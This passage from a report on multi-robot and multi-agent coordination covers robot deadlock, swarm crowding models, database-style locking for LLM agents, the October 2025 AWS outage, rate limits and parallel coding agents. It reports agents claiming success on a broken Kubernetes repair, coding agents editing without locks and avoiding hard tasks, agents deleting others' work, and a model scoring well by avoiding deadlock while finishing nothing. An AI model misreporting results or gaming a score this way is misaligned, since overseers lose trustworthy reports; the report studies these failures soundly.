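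Another solution is central planning, in which one computer plans every robot's path. A robot on a grid has five options at each step, because it can move in four directions or wait. Two robots therefore have 25 combined moves and ten have nearly 10 million, so a planner that searches every combination soon becomes too slow. Conflict-based search avoids much of this work by planning each robot's path separately and then checking for collisions. When two paths collide, it tries two alternatives, one that bars the first robot from that place at that time and one that bars the second. It repeats this until no collisions remain. The result is the best possible plan, but finding it can still take too long when the robots are crowded together.

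Giving robots priorities takes much less computation. A planner can route the most important robot first, then route each of the others around those already planned, although the last robots may wait a long time. Robots can also settle the order themselves by following a fixed rule, such as always giving way to the right, or by bidding to go first. Chandra and colleagues use the example of an ambulance robot and a delivery robot at a crossing. Either order would be safe, but the ambulance should go first, and a right-hand rule may send the delivery robot instead. An owner can avoid this by ranking its robots in advance, as long as each robot can tell the other's rank.

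Random waiting needs no ranks or communication. Suppose each robot backs away from the door and waits one, two, three or four seconds, chosen at random. Two robots choose the same time in 25 per cent of cases and have to try again. The chance that they are still stuck after three attempts is under 2 per cent. With five robots, however, one robot has a shorter wait than all the others in only 48 per cent of attempts. Random waiting is therefore a good fallback for two robots but works poorly at a busy entrance. It also fails if the robots have no room to back away.

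A time limit on waiting can help in other kinds of deadlock. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes experiments by Ijspeert and colleagues in which two to six small robots had to pull four sticks out of the ground. Each stick needed two robots, so a robot that found one held on and waited for help. With fewer robots than sticks and no time limit, every robot is eventually holding a stick, and none is free to help. Letting go after a while fixes this, and there is an optimal time to wait. With more robots than sticks, a robot can wait forever because some others are always free.

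The most promising designs for doorways combine local avoidance with brief joint planning. Chandra and colleagues describe one in which robots normally use ORCA. When a robot's average speed falls below a threshold, it and its neighbours exchange positions and goals, then each draws up the same small grid and solves the same planning problem. They all get the same answer, so they need no central controller. In some tests this raised the success rate from 15 to 99 per cent. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a similar method for robots that learned to navigate by trial and error, which also got them through doorways and corridors where they had stalled without it.

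Joint planning is computationally feasible here because most such encounters involve only two to four robots, and four robots on a grid have 625 combined moves. However, it depends on radio, and a robot that misses a message may solve a different problem from the others and follow the wrong plan without detecting the error.

### Why more robots can do less

Even robots that never collide or get stuck lose time avoiding each other. Lerman and Galstyan modelled this in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* (2002). Their robots search an area for small pucks and carry them to a home zone. When two robots meet, each stops, turns at a random angle and moves on.

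*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* restates the model with numbers. A robot with nobody in its way takes 16 seconds to carry a puck home. In a group of *N* robots, where each encounter costs *t* seconds, the trip takes about

16 × (1 + 0.08 × *t* × *N*) seconds.

The 0.08 reflects how often robots meet near home, where they are most crowded. If an encounter costs 3 seconds, the trip takes about 35 seconds in a group of five and 54 seconds in a group of ten. Ten robots still deliver more than five do, but less than twice as much.

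In a crowd, however, a robot that turns away from one neighbour often meets another, so *t* also increases with group size. The trip time then includes a term that grows with the square of *N*, while the number of robots carrying pucks grows at most in proportion to *N*, so total output must eventually fall. In simulations with 1 to 10 robots and 20 pucks, the time to finish the job fell at first, then rose beyond a certain group size. Each added robot made all the others less productive, even while the group was still getting faster.

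The layout also affects crowding. The home zone was at the edge of the area, which concentrated the traffic. Sugawara and colleagues put theirs in the centre and found that doubling the number of robots roughly halved the time when the robots did not signal to each other. A fleet owner with a crowding problem might therefore do better to move the charging station or add a second one than to buy smarter robots.

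Hamann, Aust and Reina, in *Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms* (2020), look for general patterns in how performance changes with group size. They are particularly interested in chains of interference, in which one robot's evasive move forces a second robot to move, which then disturbs a third. They argue that the shape of the curve can help an engineer judge whether small or large groups of robots are getting in each other's way. One of the formulas they use comes from computing, where adding processors can also slow a system down. Compared with a single robot, the output of *N* robots is

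*S* = *N* / (1 + σ(*N* − 1) + κ*N*(*N* − 1)).

Here σ represents queueing for something shared, such as a doorway, and κ represents the slowdown from every robot having to deal with every other. The best group size is the square root of (1 − σ)/κ. With the invented values σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.005, the best size is √190, or about 14 robots.

| Robots | Total output (one robot = 1) | Output per robot |
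|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.85 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 5.47 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 5.19 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 3.72 | 0.09 |

Forty robots do less work than five. The peak is quite flat, with ten robots achieving 96 per cent of what 14 do, so a sensible owner would probably stop at ten. Hamann and colleagues likewise recommend subtracting the cost of each robot before choosing a group size. They also recommend keeping the working area the same while adding robots. If the area grows with the swarm, the density stays constant and the demonstration can't reveal a crowding problem.

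Hamann and colleagues also use a formula designed for robot swarms, *P* = *aN*<sup>*b*</sup>*e*<sup>*cN*</sup>, in which *b* represents the benefit of working together and *c*, a negative number, represents interference. *P* peaks at *N* = −*b*/*c*, so *b* = 1 and *c* = −0.07 would also put the peak at about 14 robots. *Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012) fitted a curve of cooperation and interference to Lerman and Galstyan's foraging results and used the fitted values to predict the output per robot.

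The best number of robots depends partly on how they coordinate. Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus compared groups of identical robots that used different coordination methods, and found that productivity started to fall at a different group size for each method. Better coordination can therefore raise that limit, at least for a while.

Robots that are in the way at one task may still be useful at another. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, simulated robots that drive over a black-and-white floor and vote on which colour covers more of it. When the robots could pass through each other, larger groups were more accurate. When they had to avoid each other, accuracy rose and then fell as the group grew. To divide a swarm among several tasks, the paper's method places each robot where it would improve performance most. In one example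 with 24 robots and four tasks, the best division was 11, 9, 3 and 1, with most of the robots on the easiest tasks. The method needs a central computer with data on how extra robots affect performance at each task, which an owner would have to measure first.

### Swarm experiments, simulated and flown

The largest groups are in simulations. Clark and colleagues ran millions of simulated missions, including a battle in which 30 to 400 drones defend a target against 50 to 100 attackers. They found that the defenders' chances depend on a few ratios, such as the two sides' rates of fire. If both sides have identical weapons with a range of 6 units, the defenders need about 83 drones against 50 attackers, according to the resulting formula. They need the larger force because they fly straight in while the attackers swerve around them.

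In another simulation, 4 to 20 underwater vehicles each search a strip of seabed, and some are lost. If the surviving vehicles share information, they can take over the lost vehicles' strips. Without communication, the group needs roughly ten times as many vehicles to cover 80 per cent of the area. Crowding hardly matters here because the vehicles come close only at the edges of their strips.

Communication in these simulations is ideal, so the other vehicles are notified instantly when one is lost. Clark and colleagues leave lost messages, delays and limited bandwidth to later work.

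Swarms flown with real drones are smaller than simulated ones. Clark and colleagues describe the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, in which US military academies flew teams of up to 25 drones against each other with model weapons. Teams did better when a shared program gave each drone a different target than when each drone chased the nearest enemy. Varying the numbers and types of drone widely in such exercises would cost too much, so Clark and colleagues turned to simulation. Chandra and colleagues cite hardware tests of a swarm in which a learned controller steered the drones and a safety filter handled the hardest encounters.

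| Experiment | Setting | Group size | Communication | Could weapons hit friends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle (Clark and colleagues) | Simulated | 30–400 against 50–100 | Ideal | No |
| Underwater search (Clark and colleagues) | Simulated | 4–20 | Instant, or none | No weapons |
| Pursuit of scattering drones (Clark and colleagues) | Simulated | 24–48 pursuers | Perfect | No |
| Swarm Challenge | Flown | Up to 25 per team | Real radio links | Model weapons only |
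| Stick-pulling | Real ground robots | 2–6 | None | No weapons |

None of the simulations by Clark and colleagues gives a collision rate. Drones in the battle push each other away, but only enemy weapons can remove one, so two friendly drones that flew into each other would both keep flying. Each drone fires at the nearest enemy, whether or not a friend is in the way. The figure of 83 defenders therefore doesn't account for losses from defenders hitting each other.

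Friendly fire would not be hard to add to the simulation, because its general formula for a drone's chance of survival already allows for any number of threats, which could include the drone's own side. The effect would probably resemble crowding, because the number of friendly pairs grows with the square of the group's size. If each pair had a one-in-1,000 chance of one drone hitting the other during the battle, there would be about three hits among 83 defenders and about 80 among 400, or one for every five drones. That overstates the danger for a widely spread swarm, where most pairs never come within range of each other, but these defenders all fly towards the same point.

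## Controlling access to shared data, machines and capacity

Two software agents can spoil each other's work even if they never change the same thing. *CoAgent* shows this with a case measured on a live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of servers. It starts each program, called a deployment, from an image, which is a packaged copy of the program.

A faulty update had put the wrong image on three deployments, including one called geo. A repair agent had to find and fix every affected deployment. A release agent had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that was supposed to use the same image as geo and would later receive a small share of users' traffic.

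1. The repair agent listed the deployments and found three with the wrong image.
2. At 4.5 seconds, the release agent looked up geo's image, which was still the bad one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, it created the canary from that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, the repair agent fixed the three deployments on its list.

Both agents reported success. The repair agent's closing check listed the new canary, but the agent decided that it was not part of the incident. No alarm went off, because the canary was not yet running. It would have started serving the bad image to users at the next release.

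### Stale reads and serial order

If the repair agent had finished before the release agent started, the canary would have copied a good image. If the release agent had finished first, the repair agent would have found four bad deployments instead of three and fixed them all. The canary ends up with a good image in either order, so the actual result matches neither.

Database engineers call the missing property serializability. Agents running at the same time have it if their combined result matches what they would have produced by running one after another in at least one possible order.

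Two stale reads caused this. The repair agent's list went out of date when the canary appeared, and the release agent's information about geo went out of date when the repair agent fixed it. Language models are prone to this because what an agent has read stays in its context, and the agent treats it as fact until something prompts it to look again.

Giving each agent its own area to change is a common precaution, but it didn't prevent this error. One agent changed only existing deployments and the other only created a new one, yet the error came from what they read, which separate areas don't control. Coding agents can also work on private copies and merge them later, but nobody can make a private copy of a live cluster with users on it.

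### Locks, leases and version checks

The oldest remedy is a lock, which prevents lost updates by letting only one agent at a time change something. In an example from *Position*, two agents read the same file, then one speeds up a function while the other fixes a bug elsewhere. Whichever saves last erases the other's work. With a lock, the second agent has to wait and then starts from the first agent's version. In most systems, several agents can hold a shared lock for reading, but only one can hold an exclusive lock for writing.

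An agent that crashes while holding a lock would block all the others forever, so lock services often grant a lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time. But as *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains, a lease can expire while its holder is only slow. The holder then carries on as if it still had the lock and overwrites the next holder's work.

Checking the lease just before writing does not solve this, because the delay can come between the check and the write. The delay can also happen in the network, as in one incident at the software host GitHub, where messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

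Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lock service grants the lock. Suppose one program gets token 33 and stalls. Its lease expires, and a second program gets token 34 and writes to the file. When the first program then sends its write with token 33, the storage system rejects it because it has already accepted a write with token 34. The storage system has to do this check because the lock service can't stop a message that is already on its way. Kleppmann considers a lock without fencing good enough if its failure would only mean doing some work twice, but not if it could corrupt data.

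A version check lets agents avoid waiting. For example, an agent that reads version 7 of a file can later ask the storage system to save its changes only if the file is still at version 7. Drone operators' software does something similar when it files a flight plan.

However, the system has to check the right versions. In the Kubernetes case, a check on the canary alone would have passed, because the canary was new and nothing else had changed it. The system would have had to check that geo, which the release agent had only read, had not changed. It would also have had to treat a new deployment as a change to the repair agent's list.

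Sometimes a system detects a conflict only after an agent has made changes. A database can roll back by restoring the old data, but the owner of a live service often needs a compensating action that reverses the effect, such as returning a deployment to its previous number of copies. Someone has to prepare for recovery in advance, because no command can bring back a deleted database unless the agent saved a copy before deleting it.

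| Mechanism | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Agents overwrite each other's changes | A crashed agent keeps the lock, or agents wait for each other forever |
| Lease | A crashed agent blocks everyone else | A slow agent writes after its lease has expired |
| Fencing token | A former lock holder's late write gets through | The storage system accepts writes without checking the token |
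| Version check | An agent saves work based on an outdated copy | The check leaves out something the agent read |
| Rollback | A cancelled job leaves half its changes behind | The system has no way to restore the old state |
| Compensating action | An unwanted change to a live service stays in place | Others have already acted on the change, or it has no reverse |

### Why slow agents strain the usual methods

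Databases have two standard ways to guarantee serializability. In two-phase locking, a job locks everything it reads or changes and, in the usual strict form, keeps all the locks until it finishes. In optimistic concurrency control, called optimistic retry here, a job runs without locks, and the system checks at the end whether anything the job read has changed. If so, the job starts again.

Both work well for jobs that take milliseconds. A language-model agent may think for minutes between reading a file and changing it. If other agents change something it has read once every *M* seconds on average, at random, the chance of a conflict during a job of *T* seconds is

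1 − *e*<sup>−*T*/*M*</sup>.

Suppose *M* is ten minutes. A database job lasting 10 milliseconds would meet a conflict about once in 60,000 runs, while a five-minute agent job would meet one in 39 per cent of runs. A twenty-minute job would fail its final check 86 per cent of the time and need more than seven attempts on average. If the agent used locks, it would succeed at the first attempt, but anyone who wanted to change the data it had read could wait up to twenty minutes.

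Agents also read much more than they need, often searching a whole code repository or listing everything on a cluster. Most changes to what they read don't affect their work, but the usual methods treat even a new line in a log like any other conflict.

*CoAgent* ran the Kubernetes case under both methods. The two agents needed 50.2 seconds when they took turns. With locks, both first locked large parts of the cluster for reading, and then each tried to change something the other had locked. The system broke the deadlock by cancelling the release agent, which had to start again, and the run took 53.1 seconds. With optimistic retry, the release agent had read the whole cluster at the start, so all three repairs counted as conflicts. The agent threw away about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

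Language models can also be bad at using locks. The coding company Cursor let equal-ranking agents coordinate through a shared file protected by a lock. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or edited the file without it. Twenty agents achieved no more than two or three would have. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that more prompting did not help. Version checks were simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks.

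Cursor used models from around the time of GPT-5.2, and newer models may well handle locks better. It would still be safer for the software around the agents to take and release locks, since ordinary code does that reliably.

### CoAgent's alternative

*CoAgent* proposes software that informs an agent of a conflict and lets it repair its own work, instead of making it wait or start again.

1. **Fix an order.** Each agent gets a rank at launch. The final result must match what the agents would have produced by running one at a time in that order.
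2. **Declare every action.** Agents act only through tools that list what they read, what they change and, where possible, how to reverse the change.
3. **Filter what agents read.** An agent sees changes by agents ranked before it, but not by those ranked after it.
4. **Apply changes at once.** If an earlier-ranked agent's change arrives late, the software undoes the later-ranked changes to that object, applies the late one and puts the others back on top. When a later-ranked change would simply replace the late one, the software only records the late one.
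5. **Notify later agents.** If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later one gets the new value before its next step. It then decides whether any of its work needs repair.
6. **Delay what nobody can undo.** An email or payment waits until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

The run is complete when no agent has anything left to change and no notification is waiting.

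Notifications go only from earlier to later ranks, because otherwise agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If each recalculates whenever the other makes a change, both numbers keep shrinking and neither agent finishes. With a fixed order, the first agent calculates once, the second corrects its answer at most once, and both stop.

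In the Kubernetes case, the repair agent ranked first. When the repair agent fixed geo, the release agent got a notification, checked geo again and changed one setting on the canary. It finished this correction 6.4 seconds after the fix. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, only a second longer than without coordination.

The main test used ten pairs of tasks, half of them simulated office work and half repairs to a live cluster. The researchers wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first. Each method had ten trials per pair, and a trial passed if the result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. Token cost is the amount of text the models processed, which providers charge for.

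| Method | Trials passed | Speed (taking turns = 1) | Token cost (taking turns = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than 13% | 1.04 | Substantially above 1 |
| Optimistic retry | Far more than 13% | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | About 5% below taking turns | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic retry led to 0.95 restarts. CoAgent kept most of the available speed, since even agents that ignored each other were only about 1.5 times as fast as agents taking turns. But all the pairs were built to conflict, so the 13 per cent pass rate doesn't show how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary work. Optimistic retry would also do better where conflicts are rare.

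CoAgent's guarantee depends on a notified agent correctly judging whether a change matters and repairing exactly the work it affects. In five of the 100 trials, the agent received the notification and misjudged it. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. The trials used a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes. But long jobs would involve many more notifications. If an agent had an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging each one, a job with 20 notifications would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

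An owner can reduce this risk with a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In this case, a short program could block user traffic to any canary whose image differs from that of the deployment it copies.

The guarantee also covers only what agents do through declared tools. *CoAgent* cites a test in which the *S-Bus* software failed to detect 74 per cent of agents' reads. To make declared tools practical, *CoAgent* uses a separate agent that builds them when other agents ask. This agent may inspect the cluster but not change it. Over 71 repair tasks, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and all twelve had a working undo operation. Kubernetes is a favourable case, though, because most of its settings are easy to save and restore.

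### The AWS outage of October 2025

In the October 2025 AWS outage, which involved no language models, a delayed Enactor (a program that applies address plans) overwrote a newer plan with an old one. A second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan while it was in use.

According to AWS, each Enactor replaced an address's plan in a single transaction, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of old and new entries. An Enactor that was blocked by another tried again. The first Enactor had to retry several times, and by the time it got through, its one-time check was out of date. The transaction ensured that each address had a complete plan, but not necessarily the newest one.

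A fencing token would probably have prevented this. If each new plan had carried a higher number than the one before, and the address system had rejected any plan with a lower number than the last one it had accepted, the delayed write would have failed. The clean-up also needed a rule against deleting a plan in use.

AWS ran the three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that one could fail without stopping the others. But deleting the live plan left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

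| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The address of the database service disappears |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the problem to the address records |
| 2:25 am | The records are back, but the system that manages physical servers stalls |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting selected machines |
| 5:28 am | New virtual servers start again, many without working network connections |
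| 6:52 am | Monitoring shows health checks failing on healthy equipment |
| 9:36 am | Engineers stop the health checks from automatically taking capacity out of service |
| 1:50 pm | New virtual servers start normally |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

The second failure involved the leases that the management system held on every physical server. To keep each lease, the system had to check in with the server every few minutes. Those checks needed the missing database, so the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running carried on, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When the database came back, the rush to renew all the leases sent the system into congestive collapse, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it.

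Network settings then also fell behind, which caused the false results from the health checker. Equipment failed one check and passed the next, so it kept dropping out of service and returning. This gave the checker more work and slowed it down further.

Besides switching off the Planner and the Enactors, AWS announced these changes:

- Before turning them back on, it would fix the race condition and add protection against applying wrong plans.
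- It would limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail.
- It would add tests of how the management system recovers its leases.
- It would limit incoming work on network settings according to the length of the queue.

The first of these deals with the original fault and the other three with the recovery, which is reasonable because the recovery took up most of the outage.

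### Sharing a limited capacity

Agents can overload a shared service even when it has enough capacity for all their work. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues ran 11 coding agents through one account with a language-model provider (*HiveMind*, 2026). Three stopped working when their connections failed, after processing about 45,000 tokens each. The service could have handled all 11 one after another, and the researchers believe that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

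In other cases, total demand is too high even though no agent is breaking a rule. Suppose ten agents share an account limited to 60 requests a minute. Each agent is allowed to make 10 new requests a minute, and one morning they all do. The provider accepts 60 of the 100 requests and rejects 40. If the agents retry the rejected requests a minute later while continuing to make new ones, the backlog of rejected requests grows.

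| Minute | New requests | Retries | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| 10 | 100 | 360 | 60 | 400 |

When ten agents share a limit of 60 requests a minute, a quota of six each keeps the total within the limit, but if only four agents are busy, they can use just 24 of the 60. Reserving three requests a minute for each agent and giving the other 30 to whoever needs them wastes less. Four busy agents that want 40 requests between them can then make them all, while 18 stay reserved for the six idle agents. When all ten are busy, they get six each.

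A quota does not reduce the amount of work. On the busy morning the agents still need 100 requests a minute and get 60, so the owner has to buy more capacity or drop some tasks.

A budget limits an agent's total use rather than its speed, so it protects the group from an agent stuck in a loop. HiveMind, scheduling software by Agyemang and colleagues, warns an agent at 85 per cent of its token budget. At 100 per cent it saves the agent's state and stops it. If the agent was halfway through changing shared files, someone has to finish or undo the change.

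The owner may also be monitoring the wrong resource. When Cursor ran hundreds of coding agents on one large machine, Lin found that the disk became the bottleneck because so many agents were compiling the same project at once. The agents also had to wait because standard programming tools use shared locks designed for one person's computer.

Priorities determine which tasks go first when there is not enough capacity for all of them. HiveMind serves the most important tasks first, then those expected to be shortest, then the oldest. Under this rule, a long, unimportant task can wait forever if higher-priority tasks keep arriving, a problem called starvation. An owner can prevent it by raising a task's priority the longer it waits, or by reserving a small share of capacity for low-priority work.

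Priorities can also conflict with locks. On the invented farm, suppose the low-priority purchasing agent locks the supplies list, then waits for its turn to use the language model. Urgent agents keep using up the model's quota, and one of them needs the supplies list. That agent must wait for the purchasing agent, which is waiting for the other urgent agents. The usual remedy is to temporarily give the lock holder the priority of the agent waiting for the lock.

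### Retries that arrive together

A retry can succeed where a request failed by chance, but retrying makes an overload worse. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because they take up more of the server's time to improve one client's chances. Retries multiply when programs call each other in layers. If a request passes through five layers and each makes three attempts, an overloaded database at the bottom can receive 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 requests instead of one. AWS generally prefers to retry in only one layer.

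Agents usually wait before retrying and wait longer after each failure, a method called exponential back-off. But agents that fail at the same moment and follow the same schedule also retry at the same moment. Adding a random delay, known as jitter, spreads out their retries.

Suppose ten agents each send a request on the hour to a server that can accept two requests a second. It accepts two and rejects eight. If every rejected agent waits exactly ten seconds before retrying, the server accepts only two more requests each time. The last two get through after 40 seconds, and the ten requests take 30 attempts. If each of the eight instead waits a random whole number of seconds from 1 to 20, the server rejects another request in only about one of every eight or nine such bursts, because three or more agents rarely choose the same second. The ten requests then take about 18 attempts.

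Random delays work less well in a long overload. Brooker (2022) explains in *What is Backoff For?* that delaying work helps in the long run only if it reduces the total amount of work. An agent that waits for each response before sending its next request slows down when it backs off, so the load falls. If an orchestrator keeps launching new agents regardless, backing off doesn't reduce the load, as in the table of growing rejections. The orchestrator needs a limit on how many agents it runs at once, or it should stop launching them when requests start to fail.

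AWS also limits retries with a token bucket. Each client starts with a stock of retries, and when those run out it can retry only at a slow, fixed rate. An alternative is a circuit breaker, which stops all requests for a while when too many fail, but AWS warns that circuit breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery.

Repeating a request can also do harm. If an agent orders fertiliser and the confirmation gets lost, a retry may order it twice. The agent can give the order a unique number and reuse that number in the retry, so that the supplier's system can ignore an order it has already processed. An operation that is safe to repeat is called idempotent.

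Agents send their requests through HiveMind, which handles retries centrally and holds back both new requests and retries when the service is busy. In tests with 10 or more simulated agents, 72 to 100 per cent of the agents failed without HiveMind, and 0 to 18 per cent failed with it. Retries were the most important part. Without them, 7 of 11 agents failed, and with only a limit on simultaneous requests, 9 of 11 failed.

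These results probably overstate HiveMind's advantage. The server was simulated too, and in the scenario modelled on the April incident, 73 per cent of the uncoordinated agents failed, against 27 per cent in the real incident. Each simulated agent gave up at its first serious error, so HiveMind was compared only with agents that never retried. The researchers argue that agents retrying separately would overload the service again, but they did not test agents that each waited a random time before retrying. The tests were also small, and in the April scenario HiveMind lost 18 per cent of its agents in one run and none in another.

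### Deadlock between software agents

Software agents can get stuck waiting for each other. For example, neither agent can continue if one has locked the flight plan and needs the supplies list, while the other has locked the supplies list and needs the flight plan.

The standard test is the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

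In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the dining philosophers problem to groups of identical language-model agents that chose their moves at the same time. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 per cent. A program that moved at random deadlocked in only 13 per cent, because its philosophers did not all make the same choice. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini.

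| Change to the rules | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.56 |
| Sometimes wait before picking up a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered agents start on the right, odd-numbered on the left | 0% | 0.73 |

The left-right rule was the best of these because it produced the most meals and needed only an extra paragraph of instructions, whereas three rounds of messages took four to five times as many calls to the model. Each zero comes from only 20 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 16 per cent.

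The equivalent for files is to have every agent lock them in the same order, such as alphabetically. An agent that holds the flight plan may then wait for the supplies list, but no agent can hold the supplies list while waiting for the flight plan. The software can enforce this by refusing locks requested out of order, even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

An agent that discovers what it needs as it works will find it difficult to follow a fixed order. It may already have locked the supplies list when it finds that it needs the flight plan. It then has to release the list, lock both in the right order, and check whether the list has changed. Otherwise the system has to detect the deadlock and cancel one of the agents, as it did in the Kubernetes case.

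A group can also avoid deadlock without getting anything done. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models that took turns in random order. With five philosophers, deadlock rates among the four closed-source models ranged from 10 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 to 53 per cent for GPT-5.4. The small open model Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87 per cent of runs. Another open model, Mistral-Small 24B, deadlocked in only 17 per cent and scored 0.83, almost as high as the best model's 0.87, but its philosophers never ate. The scoring gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock, whether or not anyone ate. An owner who tracks only deadlocks and conflicts could likewise overrate a group that finishes nothing, so the number of finished tasks should be tracked alongside them.

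## Dividing work among coding agents

Programmers usually work on separate copies of the code instead of locking files. They later merge their changes into the shared version, most often with a program called Git. Coding agents can do the same. Tests can then check the merged code automatically, so researchers have better measurements of parallel agents in software development than in any other field.

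Separate copies stop agents from overwriting each other halfway through a task. They also put off any disagreement until the merge.

### Clean merges that fail

A merge tool compares text. If two agents changed the same lines, it reports a textual conflict and someone has to decide between them. If they changed different lines, it combines the changes without warning, even when the result doesn't work. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a simple example in which two agents work on a service that looks up prices in a database.

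1. Agent A adds a cache, which keeps copies of recent answers. It also makes the existing update function delete a price from the cache whenever that price changes.
2. Agent B, on a separate copy, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database.
3. The two changes merge without a conflict.
4. A customer looks up a price of 100. B's function cuts it to 80, but the next lookup still returns 100 from the cache.

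Each change works on its own, but A's new cache requires every price update to clear it, and B had no way to know that. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that research on merging also recognises failures in between, where the merged code breaks the programming language's grammar or fails to build. Those are easy to catch because the compiler reports them. Catching the wrong price takes an integration test that runs the merged code using both changes.

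Nobody has a good figure for how often agents' separate changes fail when combined. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes from the history of Django, a widely used web framework. One of 834 runs produced a failure that neither change caused alone. They then built tasks in which one change altered a Django function that the other agent had to use, and 105 of 108 runs failed. These tasks were designed to fail, whereas the historical changes had been through human review, which had probably made them compatible. A short message describing the finished change prevented failure in 89 of the 108 runs.

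Their first measurements had shown far more interference in the historical pairs, because they had tested each change only with its own tests but the merged code with both sets. If B's change broke one of A's tests by itself, they counted the failure as interference. A team measuring interference should run the same full set of tests on each change alone and on the merged code.

### ParallACT

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ParallACT, a set of 155 paired tasks from 11 open-source projects. Each pair is two requests that different developers might make independently.

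In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests need changes to the same code, and two solutions that are each correct alone don't work when merged. One pair comes from the automation tool Ansible and concerns a function that checks whether a name is valid. The first request tightens the rules for single names, and the second adds an option to accept dotted names such as "foo.bar". A careful programmer can satisfy both, but two agents working separately will each rewrite the function in their own way.

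In the 70 complementary pairs, the two changes must share an interface, meaning the names, inputs and outputs through which parts of a program connect. For example, in the security scanner Vuls, one request is to recognise a make of network switch, and the other is to label the switch's software according to the recognised make.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs of requests. The table shows token use relative to one agent doing both requests. A parallel run passed if any of three ways of merging the code worked, including one that used a small model trained to resolve conflicts.

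| How the work was organised | Contradictory: passed | Token cost | Complementary: passed | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two sub-agents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
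| Parallel, free to send messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, messages at set points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, messages, each knowing both requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Coding skill does not explain most of the fall from 62 to 16 per cent. When the agents could run the tests for their own requests, 98 per cent of the halves of contradictory pairs passed, but only 38 per cent of the pairs worked once merged. A single agent with the same tests passed 98 per cent of the pairs.

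Telling agents about each other had no clear effect, since a rise from 16 to 26 per cent on 50 pairs could easily be chance. Six combinations of coding tools and open-weight models (which anyone can download) attempted all 155 pairs, and on the contradictory ones they averaged 19 per cent with or without that information. Letting agents exchange messages helped a little. The best version, in which agents exchanged messages at set points and each had a separate inbox, reached 32 and 77 per cent, at 2.23 and 1.39 times the cost of a single agent. Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code worked as well or better and cost much less.

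The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, but they left about a third of the messages unread and read only a little over a fifth before making their first edit. Even when agents with contradictory requests reached a specific agreement, 61 per cent of their runs ended in a merge conflict, often because both agents then edited the function they had agreed on. Deciding which agent would write the function helped more. When both agents knew both requests, they settled this in 85 per cent of their conversations about contradictory pairs, and those runs passed 61 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for the rest.

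Working in sequence also caused some same-side harm. In 23 per cent of hand-offs on contradictory pairs, the second agent deleted at least half the lines that the first had added. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the rate across all pairs, from 15 to 30 per cent. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the first agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task. An owner could probably prevent much of this harm by passing on the first agent's request along with its code.

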